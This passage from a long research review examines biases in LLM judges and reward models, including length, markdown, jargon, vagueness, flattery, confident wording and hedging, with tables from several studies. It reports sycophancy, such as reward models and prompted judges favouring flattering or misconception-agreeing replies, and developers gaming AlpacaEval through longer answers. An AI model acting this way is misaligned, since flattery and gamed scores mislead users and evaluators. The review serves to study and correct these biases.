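| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% (41.9%) | 50.0% (50.0%) | 64.3% (51.6%) |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% (18.2%) | 15.7% (25.3%) | 24.4% (30.3%) |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% (4.5%) | 2.6% (5.9%) | 2.9% (6.8%) |

One line of prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate by 41 points. Alpaca 7B hardly moved, since its answers lost at any length.

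The correction starts from a formula for the judge's verdicts. It extends the Bradley–Terry model in much the same way as the term for answer order did:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\left(\theta_m-\theta_b \;+\; \phi\,\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s} \;+\; (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid, m is the tested model and b is the baseline. The first term is the difference in general strength between m and b. In the second term, ℓ is the length of an answer, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ is the weight the judge gives to length. Because tanh flattens out, each further increase in length counts for less. The third term accounts for the difficulty of instruction x, which can affect the two models differently.

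Suppose φ is 1 and a model is exactly as good as the baseline, so the first and third terms are zero. If its answers are one standard deviation longer, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, and the model wins 68% of the time. At two standard deviations, it wins 72% of the time. Dubois and colleagues fit the formula to the judge's verdicts, then set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate, which brings this model back to 50%.

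The corrected ranking of models also matched the ranking from Chatbot Arena's human voters more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. One older version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. The judge had apparently been giving length more weight than Arena voters did, though the evidence is not conclusive because the improvement in correlation has a p-value of 0.07.

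### Whether length is part of quality

Setting the length term to zero assumes that length is not part of quality. Dubois and colleagues treat it as an undesirable mediator, a way for a model to win without being better. But they estimate φ from ordinary answers, in which length and content vary together. If one model writes more because it includes a step that the other skips, and the judge rewards the step, the regression may attribute the reward to length, and the correction will then remove that reward. The team added a mild penalty on large values of φ, mainly to stop developers from cheating by cutting short the answers their models were bad at, and this penalty limits the problem but does not eliminate it.

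In the table, GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers still score about 10 points below its detailed ones after the correction. The concise answers may have lost something readers needed, or some of the bias may remain. The regression cannot distinguish these explanations because none of its inputs describe what the extra words contained.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length affects judges' preferences mostly because longer answers contain more information. They assume that an answer's quality is the sum of two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and the absence of insults, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. They measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how hard the text is to predict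 from the instruction. A second copy of a paragraph is easy to predict, so it adds length but no information.

They tested this by pasting GPT-4's answer three times in a row and comparing the result with ordinary GPT-4 answers. GPT-4, which was also the judge, picked the tripled version less than half the time, whereas a judge that simply rewarded length would have preferred it. GPT-4 also marked down answers that the team had filled with broad, unrelated detail. Answers prompted to be comprehensive beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones.

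This is good evidence against a crude preference for word count. It is weaker evidence that the judge values information as people do, because Hu and colleagues define both parts of quality, desirability and information mass, relative to whoever is judging. Their formula would fit a judge with odd preferences just as well. Tripling an answer also doesn't resemble the padding that models produce, which tends to restate a point in different words.

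Researchers also interpret the gains from prompting for detail differently. A prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's AlpacaEval win rate from 50% to 70.2%. Hu and colleagues present this as an improvement in the answers, while Dubois and colleagues treat the gain from a similar request for detail as gaming the benchmark.

The right amount of detail depends on the question. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) account for this when they measure wordiness. They wrote the shortest correct, clear and sufficient answer to each of 304 simple prompts, and they count only the characters a model produces beyond that length. When a user asks for the capital of Australia, anything after "Canberra" is excess, but explaining why Canberra became the capital takes far more than one word. No fixed bonus or penalty for length can be right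 for both questions.

### Reward models that came to penalise length

Length is easier to separate from quality in mathematics, because a solution can become longer without becoming more or less correct. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, therefore tested five reward models on grade-school maths problems. They had a small Llama model attempt each problem 100 times, then kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect one (184 words). The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words, with instructions to keep the same answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

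| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The oldest model, built on a small network called DeBERTa, could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length. When the correct solution was much longer, the model chose it 84% of the time, but only because it preferred long answers. It would presumably have chosen the wrong solution just as often if that had been the longer one, though Fein and colleagues did not include verbose wrong solutions.

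The four newer models are instead biased against long answers. They usually recognise a correct solution when it is concise, but when it is padded, they prefer the wrong one in a further 7.5% to 25% of cases. They still pick the correct solution more than half the time. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this overcorrected for it.

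Part of the drop may have other causes. The small model that did the rewriting could have introduced mistakes, and a solution nearly three times as long takes more checking. Some penalty for padding would be reasonable, since 477 words is too long for a problem about how many apples are left, but a reader would still prefer a long correct solution to a short wrong one. The size of the drop also depends on the base model as well as the data. The three Skywork models share a training method, yet their accuracy fell by 7.5 to 14 points.

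The newer models do not always penalise length. On RewardBench 2, a broader test that includes chat and safety questions, all five gave higher scores to longer answers. The correlation between length and score was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the others. These figures pool answers to different questions, and answers to questions that call for length may simply score higher. Among 64 answers to the same question, the correlation was much weaker, averaging about 0.1 in strength on AlpacaEval prompts. Even so, a model can favour long answers on one dataset and penalise them on another, so a single number for its length bias may be misleading.

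### Padding an answer and cutting it short

Soumik (2026) tested five prompted judges, instead of reward models, on two sets of pairs between April and June 2025. The study is also called *Judging the Judges* but is separate from Shi and colleagues' work on answer order.

The first set had 50 pairs, ten each from mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual questions and instruction following. For each pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer, averaging 64 words, and then an expanded version, averaging 178, that was supposed to add no new facts, so the expected verdict was a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer answer minus the share in which it picked the shorter one.

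The second set had 25 pairs, each matching a full answer of about 485 words with a version cut to roughly 40% of that length, so that the longer answer was more complete. A judge that simply favoured longer answers would also pass this test, so the two results need to be read together. In the table, the reasoning column gives the padding score when the judge was prompted to analyse the answers step by step before deciding.

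| Judge | Padding score | Padding score with reasoning | Picked the complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |

In Soumik's interpretation, the Gemini models and Llama reward length for its own sake, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 respond to content. The evidence is stronger for the first claim than for the second. A judge that tossed a coin for each of 50 pairs would score at least 0.40 in either direction less than 1% of the time, but at least 0.12 in either direction nearly half the time, so Claude's apparent preference for brevity could easily be chance. The paper still lists a preference for conciseness in all the judges among its main claims, which contradicts these figures.

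Step-by-step reasoning did not reduce the preference for longer answers in any of the judges. Reasoning first can prevent some mistakes, as it did when GPT-4 solved mathematics problems before judging answers to them. If the preference for length were a mistake of this kind, the scores measuring it should have fallen. They stayed level or rose, which is more consistent with judges counting the extra words as a merit.

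Judges that prefer the longer answer may sometimes be right. Soumik assumed that the two answers in each pair should tie, but collected no human ratings to check this. Someone who asks for help with a maths problem may find a 178-word answer clearer than a 64-word one, even if the longer answer adds no facts. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposed expansion was also shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, so a judge that preferred the longer answer in them was choosing the original over its rewrite. The study also found a larger bias towards formatting than towards length.

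### Why a much larger audit found almost nothing

Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two judges with the highest padding scores, were also among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues audited, where they showed practically no preference for length. The audit measured the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers, over ordinary MT-Bench pairs. The correlation was 0.0011 for Llama and 0.0025 for Gemini, and the highest for any judge was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini. Norman and colleagues suggest that length has become a much smaller practical concern since 2023, though they warn that they used only one prompt and one way of measuring it.

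If we record only which answer is longer and ignore ties, the correlation is the same quantity as Soumik's score. The comparison for Llama is therefore roughly 0.44 against 0.001, a difference that needs explaining.

Some of the difference must come from the pairs. Soumik tried to hold content constant, so even a mild preference for length can decide the verdict. In ordinary pairs one answer is often clearly better, and the preference then has little effect, just as a preference for the first answer matters little when the judge detects a large gap in quality. But this cannot explain the whole difference. If only a quarter of the MT-Bench pairs were close, and Llama behaved on them as it did on Soumik's, the overall correlation would still be about 0.11. For the correlation to fall to 0.0011 this way, only one pair in 400 could be close.

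Opposite effects could also cancel out. A judge might favour long essays and short code, or it might favour length in a set of pairs where the longer answers happen to be worse, and a correlation over the whole set would not show either preference. But it would be surprising if cancellation left all 21 judges so near zero, unless the cause lay in the pairs or the calculation, which were the same for every judge.

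One possible cause of a near-zero length preference is the way the calculation handles swapped answers. A judge that always picks the longer answer will pick the first slot in one order and the second slot in the other. If the calculation records the winning slot each time but keeps the length difference from the original order, the two verdicts cancel out and the judge appears to have no length preference. A near-zero figure is meaningful only if the calculation swaps the lengths along with the answers.

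If its calculation is sound, the audit can show that length is not driving verdicts across a typical benchmark, but not what a judge does when length is the main difference between two answers. Soumik's pairs test this directly, but they are few and artificial, and they cannot show how often such cases occur in practice.

### How much of the preference people share

Neither study compares the judges' preference for length with that of people reading the same answers, but Mikhailov and colleagues did so in PRIMEAPE. The judges picked the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and the human annotators in 60.2%. A rater whose choices were unrelated to length would pick the longer answer 50% of the time. Relative to that baseline, the human annotators showed about two thirds of the judges' preference for long answers, and the remaining 4.7 percentage points are excess.

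Haste is probably not the only reason the annotators favored longer answers. They spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair, checked facts where necessary and wrote a reason for every choice, so their labels are closer to considered judgments than votes on Chatbot Arena are. Longer answers may have been better more often. Still, although the totals match, people and judges may have preferred different long answers or had different reasons.

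Judges favor longer answers more than people do mainly when the two answers differ greatly in length. On overall quality, judges and people differed by only 0.2 points when the answers were within 25% of each other in length. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges picked it 9.1 points more often than people did. This may explain what happened to AlpacaEval. Its designers found that people and judges had similar preferences on the answers available at the time, but developers then produced much longer answers, on which judges and people differ more.

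The excess also varied by criterion, from 1.4 points for relevance to 6.5 for naturalness. For naturalness, the judges were asked which answer seemed more human, and there is no obvious reason the longer one should. A general impression of thoroughness may be influencing their choice. The excess was between 7.5 and 8.9 points in English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu. It was slightly negative in Hindi and Yoruba, but close to zero once the team excluded three weak judges that often failed to give a valid verdict.

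These measurements may not apply to the judges now in use. The newest models in Norman and colleagues' audit came out in March 2026, and the newest judge in PRIMEAPE, GPT-5, is older.

### What a reversible preference implies

Some judges prefer longer answers and others prefer shorter ones. The DeBERTa reward model favours padding so strongly that it appears competent at mathematics, while its successors penalise padding so heavily that they choose wrong answers over padded ones. Asking GPT-4o to reason first seems to shift it from no length preference to preferring longer answers, though 50 pairs are too few to be sure.

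This looks more like an adjustable weight on length than an understanding of when detail helps. A judge that understood when detail helps would reward adding a missing step and ignore a restatement, and training it to stop rewarding padding would not make it prefer a wrong solution to a wordy correct one. In terms of the AlpacaEval formula, the developers of the newer reward models seem to have pushed φ below zero on maths problems, when it needed to depend on the content of the extra words. Fein and colleagues also reduced the effect of padding by removing a single length-related direction from the models' activations, which is easier to explain if length has its own weight.

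The reversal should be interpreted cautiously because it comes from comparing an old, weak reward model with newer, stronger ones that differ in much besides their training data. None of these studies retrained a single model and observed its preference reverse. An adjustable preference also doesn't by itself show that a model lacks a concept of quality. An editor whose newspaper has run out of space will start to prefer shorter articles, and she still knows what makes an article good. But she would not replace a correct article with a false one to save space, and the newer reward models sometimes prefer a short false answer to a longer correct one.

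Judges also respond to more than length. GPT-4 rejected answers that repeated themselves word for word, though a preference for length alone would have favoured them. The newer reward models can usually tell a correct solution from an incorrect one when both are short. So these models probably represent some of what makes detail useful, and length then raises or lowers their assessment. If so, the failure is in how the verdict combines the two, which is closer to a readout failure than to a different concept of quality. People share part of this preference, which may be a shortcut or a sound judgment that longer answers are often better.

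A model may learn from human text that an explanation should be as long as the reader needs. Developers then train it on choices between answers, and how often the longer answer wins in that data can change how much weight the model gives to length. Including more pairs where the shorter answer wins shifts the model's average preference, but it doesn't teach the model which long answers deserved to win.

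A more direct test would start with an answer that lacks a necessary step and compare two longer versions of equal length, one that adds the step and one that only restates what is already there. A judge that relies on length alone would score the two versions the same. Soumik's two sets of pairs resemble this test, but the padded answers and the complete ones differ greatly in length, and an answer that stops partway through is easy to spot.

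## Lists, jargon and vague claims tested on models and people

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people share models' preferences for five features of an answer: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). People, reward models and prompted judges all chose between the same two versions of each answer.

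### Why each answer needs two rewrites

The obvious way to make a counterfactual pair is to have a language model add the feature to an existing answer, but models also make unrequested corrections. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o corrects typos nearly every time it rewrites a text, whatever the instruction. Comparing the rewrite with the original then measures the combined effect of the feature and the corrected typos.

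Their remedy is to have the model rewrite its own rewrite, this time removing the feature. Suppose a reward model gives an answer 5 points, would give it 6 without its typos, and deducts half a point for jargon. A first rewrite that adds jargon and also corrects the typos scores 5.5, so jargon appears to add half a point. A second rewrite that removes the jargon but keeps the typos corrected scores 6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the true effect of jargon, a loss of half a point.

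Reber and colleagues prove that this works on average under two conditions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on the direction, so adding jargon has to tidy the text as much as removing it does. The side effects must also change the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present.

The first condition looks doubtful for some of the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues made. In the vagueness pair they print, the specific version is running prose and the vague one is a series of labelled points, so the two also differ in structure. Their example of a lengthened answer adds new facts (jogging, 30 minutes a day, cortisol) as well as words. The appendix also prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying error, because if that instruction had been used, both versions would have kept their lists and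 raters would have had little reason to prefer one so strongly.

### Skew and miscalibration

Bharadwaj and colleagues calculate two numbers for each feature. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature:

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(\Delta s_i > 0)$$

N is the number of pairs, and Δsᵢ is the score of the version with the feature minus the score of the version without it. 𝟙 is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A prompted judge chooses a version instead of scoring both, so its choice replaces the condition. The skew for people is based on the majority vote of three raters.

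Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority disagree:

$$\text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\,\mathbb{1}(\Delta s_i > 0) - h_i\,\right|$$

Here hᵢ is 1 if the majority preferred the version with the feature and 0 otherwise. Five invented jargon pairs show how the two measures differ.

| Pair | Score difference | Model's choice | Votes for jargon | Majority's choice | Conflict |
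|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.2 | Jargon | 3 of 3 | Jargon | No |
| 2 | +0.4 | Jargon | 1 of 3 | Plain | Yes |
| 3 | −0.3 | Plain | 2 of 3 | Jargon | Yes |
| 4 | +0.1 | Jargon | 0 of 3 | Plain | Yes |
| 5 | −0.9 | Plain | 1 of 3 | Plain | No |

The model's skew is 3/5 (60%), the human skew is 2/5 (40%), and miscalibration is 3/5 (60%). With skews 20 points apart, miscalibration could have been as low as 20%, but it is higher because the model and the raters choose jargon in different pairs.

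Both measures ignore the size of the score difference, so pair 4 counts as much as pair 1. The proof for double rewriting applies to average scores, not counts of wins. Leftover rewriting errors can still reverse the result of a near-tie like pair 4, and random reversals pull skew towards 50%.

### What people and models chose

The team used 100 pairs per feature. For lists, jargon and length, they took single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they used generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing. GPT-4o wrote all the answers and rewrites.

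Three people judged each pair. Most were paid participants from the survey site Prolific, who had to explain each choice in writing and could judge at most three pairs per feature. The vagueness questions needed expertise, so three of the paper's authors judged those. The model judges were four reward models, all trained on a preference dataset called Skywork, and three prompted language models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

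On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but about 15% for lists. The reward models picked the list version 89.5% of the time, and people picked it about as often. The reward models picked the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people picked it 33.7%.

The reward models chose the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, which is close to an even split. People chose it only 20.9% of the time, a clear preference for the plain version.

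In the sycophancy test, the prompted judges picked the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models picked it slightly less often than people did.

Chance produces a conflict rate near 50%, so a rate above 50% does not by itself show that a model has people's preferences backwards. A model that picked the jargon version at random 47.5% of the time would conflict with the majority on about 49% of pairs. A judge that always rejected jargon would still conflict with the majority on 20.9%.

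The human labels are also noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as ⅔, so three people tossing coins would score 75% on average. The raters scored 71.9% on length, 74.1% on sycophancy, 77.3% on jargon and 80.7% on lists, and the authors scored 85.7% on vagueness. People tended to prefer shorter answers, but they hardly agreed on which pairs were the exceptions, so no model could have predicted them. The difference in skew between models and people is therefore more trustworthy than the conflict rate.

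### What the training data rewarded

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection to find out where the reward models' preferences came from. When only one of the two answers was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The team treats these as human choices, although the collection merges several datasets and models labelled part of it.

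In Bradley–Terry terms, 65.5% corresponds to a gap of 0.64 points in favour of structure, and 54.4% to a gap of 0.18 points in favour of jargon. The jargon figure is hard to reconcile with the counterfactual pairs, where people chose the plain version about four times in five. The team suggests that jargon stands out more when it is the main difference between two answers. Technical terms in ordinary answers may also tend to come with expert content, and annotators may have been choosing that content. A reward model trained on those choices can learn to reward the vocabulary instead.

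The team then measured how strongly the amount of each feature correlates with choices on the counterfactual pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. The team describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' choices, but that comparison ignores the sign of the correlations. On average, people leaned slightly against the features that the models' choices favored.

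### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

If the reward models learned these preferences from their training data, training them on different data should change the preferences. The team took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer, and kept the same winner. They then retrained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, with some ordinary examples mixed in for lists and jargon. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

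| Feature | Change in skew | Change in conflict with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

Retraining reduced average conflict from 39.4% to 32.5% and barely changed RewardBench scores. Nearly all of the reduction came from vagueness and jargon. Conflict over lists and sycophancy stayed the same or rose slightly. The reward models had already favored lists about as much as people did, and sycophancy a little less, so retraining left them favoring both less than people did.

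If every changed verdict in the length row went from the longer version to the shorter one, about 15 verdicts in 100 changed. Conflict fell by only 3.4 points, so roughly nine of those verdicts moved towards the human majority and six moved away from it. People preferred the shorter version in about two thirds of the pairs, so switching randomly chosen verdicts to the shorter version would have done as well. The same calculation for jargon gives about 21 changes towards the majority and four away, which is also close to what random switching would achieve.

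Retraining reduced the models' preference for long and technical answers, but there is no sign that it helped them identify which of those answers were worse than the alternatives. Noisy labels could be hiding some improvement, but the new pairs were unlikely to teach that distinction because the long or technical answer was always the rejected one. Developers of newer reward models seem to have overcorrected for length in a similar way.

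### Markdown, judges and voters

The evidence on formatting is less consistent. Soumik, whose study also tested padding, had five model judges compare 50 pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold text. The judges saw each pair in both orders. Two people chose which version they would rather read and use in 30 of the pairs, and they picked markdown 57% of the time. On the same 30 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 3.3 70B 73% and GPT-4o 53%.

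The human sample is very small. The two raters, one of whom was Soumik, agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would give. The confidence interval for the 57% is about 44% to 70%. Gemini's preference is far outside that interval, but Llama's is only just outside it.

In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, by contrast, people chose structured answers almost nine times in ten. Most of Soumik's judges and the Skywork-trained reward models have a similarly strong preference, so whether formatting counts as a bias depends mainly on which human raters one believes. The tasks also differ, because asking GPT-4o to make an answer more structured can improve its organisation, whereas Soumik tried to change only the presentation.

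The judges' preference for formatting seems to depend on whether it suits the subject. Soumik scores each judge by the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time on mathematics questions, for a score of +1.00, but scored +0.25 and 0 on creative writing. GPT-4o scored −0.45 on creative writing, which means it preferred prose. Each subject had only ten pairs, but the pattern fits this interpretation. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the overall score from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude, although it had not reduced any judge's preference for length.

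Public votes provide a much larger human sample. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena at the time, examines how much of a model's rank came from style. It extends the Bradley–Terry model much as the AlpacaEval correction does, with terms for lists, headings and bold text as well as length. For each feature, the formula divides the difference between the two answers by their total, normalises the result, and multiplies it by the weight that voters give to that feature. Dividing by the total means that 40 words against 20 counts as a large difference and 520 against 500 as a small one.

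When LMSYS included all the features, the weight was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one normalised unit is one standard deviation, a model that is one unit ahead of an equally strong rival on length wins 56% of the time, and a model one unit ahead on lists wins 51%. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

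Even small weights changed the rankings, because some models differ from their rivals on several features in almost every answer. After the correction, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational, so, like the AlpacaEval correction, it may attribute to length an effect that comes from useful content.

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the weights on style were fairly stable between April and July 2025. The site, now named Arena, later extended this work to emoji and tone and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The ranking still includes style control, according to Arena's *FAQ*. But Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the operators stopped applying style control by default to answers from search tools, where style affected votes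 differently. The weight voters give to style depends on the task, as does the judges' preference for markdown.

### Which preferences people share

Lists are the clearest case of a shared preference. The reward models and the Prolific raters favored them about equally, so the reward models' choices here give no reason to suspect a different concept of quality. Prompted judges may favor lists more than people do, if Soumik's two readers are typical. Nobody has shown that the preference for lists is a shortcut, and lists may really be easier to use. Testing this would require having people work with the answers and measuring how well they do.

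People and models both seem to use length as a shortcut for judging quality, and the models seem to rely on it more. Mikhailov and colleagues found that people choose the longer of two ordinary answers more often than not. But when GPT-4o lengthened an answer on request, people chose the shorter version in two thirds of the pairs, while the reward models kept choosing the longer one. People seem to treat length as a sign of content and to stop doing so when the longer answer doesn't say more.

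Jargon is a better candidate for concept mismatch, because people preferred the version with jargon in only one pair in five. The models lack a penalty that most readers apply. The audience may partly explain this, since the rewriting prompt asked for language suited to technically proficient readers, but the questions and the raters both came from the general public. Specialists might not have minded the jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not ask the models which version a beginner would understand. If the models could answer that correctly and still scored the two versions about equally, the fault would be closer to a readout failure.

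The reward models picked the vague version in about 61% of pairs, far more often than the authors did. They do not seem to have learned this from the training labels, because vagueness had much the same relationship to choices in the training data as in the authors' votes. That favours a mismatch between model and human preferences over a shortcut copied from annotators. But the authors knew what the vague versions looked like and expected them to be worse, and no ordinary readers judged these pairs. The reward models may also have been responding to the labelled points in the vague versions, since they favour lists. The case for a mismatch is therefore weaker than the size of the gap suggests, and pairs with identical formatting would test it better.

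All of these models now have successors, and newer judges still reward stylistic habits. Peng, Jing and colleagues (*Not X, but When*, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 favours a Mandarin construction meaning "not X, but Y" whether or not the context calls for it. GPT-6.1 Sol has the same bias, but much more weakly. The researchers collected no human votes on the same pairs.

The reward models favored sycophantic replies no more often than people did, but the prompted judges favored them 25 to 35 points more often. The human raters were evenly split, so the judges were not reproducing a preference of theirs. On these pairs alone, that would count as a mismatch between model and human concepts of quality. However, the raters were reading replies to opinions that someone else had supposedly expressed, so none of the flattery was aimed at them. People might choose the flattering reply much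 more often if it complimented their own view of modern art, and the judges' preference would then be a shortcut that humans also take.

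## Confident, authoritative and flattering answers

People sometimes choose a persuasive reply that agrees with a mistaken user, even when they are not that user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested this with 266 misconceptions. For each one, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. A person wrote a short reply that only corrected the user, and a language model wrote two longer replies. One corrected the user and explained why, and the other argued convincingly that the user was right.

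The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a reply that agreed with a user's misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions, which Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also tended to choose the explained correction over the agreeing reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

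The 95% figure makes the reward model look worse than it is, because a bare correction is a weak answer and the agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model. The crowd workers could not look anything up, so they had to tell good arguments for true claims from good arguments for false ones by reading alone. Their mistakes probably had little to do with enjoying praise.

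The team also put a short exchange before the conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. The same reward model was then better at picking truthful replies out of thousands written by a model told to be sycophantic. The exchange contains no information about the misconceptions, so the improvement suggests a readout failure, although a request for the truth may also change what counts as a good reply.

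### How confident wording affects people and judges

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told several models to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in either an authoritative or a cautious, uncertain tone. Crowd workers marked the texts for errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error.

The crowd workers underestimated the number of factual errors, especially in assertive texts. They also thought that cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the authors had found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The authors knew what they were testing, so their checks were not fully neutral, but this is one of the few studies to compare quick ratings with careful ones. It suggests that people use confidence as a shortcut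 for judging accuracy and would reject that shortcut after checking.

The effect of confident wording varies widely among judges. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers that people had already compared and had a model make the worse answer sound more confident and the better one less so. They then counted how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong. They repeated the test with references to authority and with flattery or agreement.

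| Judge | Confident wording | References to authority | Flattery or agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% | 3.1% | 8.1% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% | 5.6% | 14.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% | 28.2% | 39.7% |
| Selene 1 Mini, a small model trained to judge | 43.8% | 21.6% | 30.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B, a reward model | 6.3% | 3.6% | 13.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, a reward model | 20.7% | 6.3% | 19.8% |

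Some of these reversals are not bias, because any rewrite can change a close verdict. Across all twelve biases in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so the changes largely cancelled out. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118. However, the team kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the human verdict, which probably removed the pairs most likely to mislead a strong judge.

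### Whether confidence is evidence of truth

In ordinary life, people who sound sure are right more often than people who hesitate. A judge that gives weight to confidence may therefore have the right concept of quality and be making a reasonable guess about which answer meets it.

An answer's tone matters much less once a listener has checked the answer with a reliable method. Suppose people sound sure 80% of the time when they are right and 40% of the time when they are wrong. A listener who starts with even odds should put the chance that an answer is right at 67% if it sounds confident and 25% if it sounds hesitant. If the listener then checks the answer with a method that is right 95% of the time, and the result is that the answer is wrong, the chance falls to about 10% for the confident answer and 2% for the hesitant one.

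Tone is also informative only if writers sound more confident when they know more, and training may weaken that link in models. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which its developers had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models when their answers were rated equally good. They call this evidence preliminary, since the models differ in other ways.

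If judges used tone as a sensible listener would, it would least affect the judges best able to check the answers. The strong general-purpose models in the table fit this pattern. But confident wording overturned more than three times as many correct verdicts by AllenAI-Llama-8B as by Skywork-Llama-8B, and accuracy doesn't explain the difference, since the two scored 83.1% and 83.0% on the original pairs.

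### The penalty for admitting doubt

Fein and colleagues tested the same five reward models they had used to study length. They took questions from four datasets covering mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, and began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". For a reward model that is capable of the task, they set out the ranking it should follow:

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

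Here r is the score, C is a correct answer, I is an incorrect one, and U marks expressed uncertainty. A direct correct answer should score highest and a direct incorrect answer lowest.

The Brier score, a standard way of scoring forecasts, gives the same order. It squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a direct answer amounts to claiming 95% confidence and a hedged one 60%, the penalties are 0.0025 for direct and correct, 0.16 for hedged and correct, 0.36 for hedged and wrong, and about 0.90 for direct and wrong. With these numbers, a judge unsure about an answer should prefer the direct version only if it estimates a greater than 77.5% chance that the answer is right.

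The reward models did not follow this ranking. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct. It also shows how often each model preferred a hedged wrong answer to a direct wrong one, averaged over the four datasets.

| Reward model | Fall in accuracy | Preferred the hedged wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 34% |
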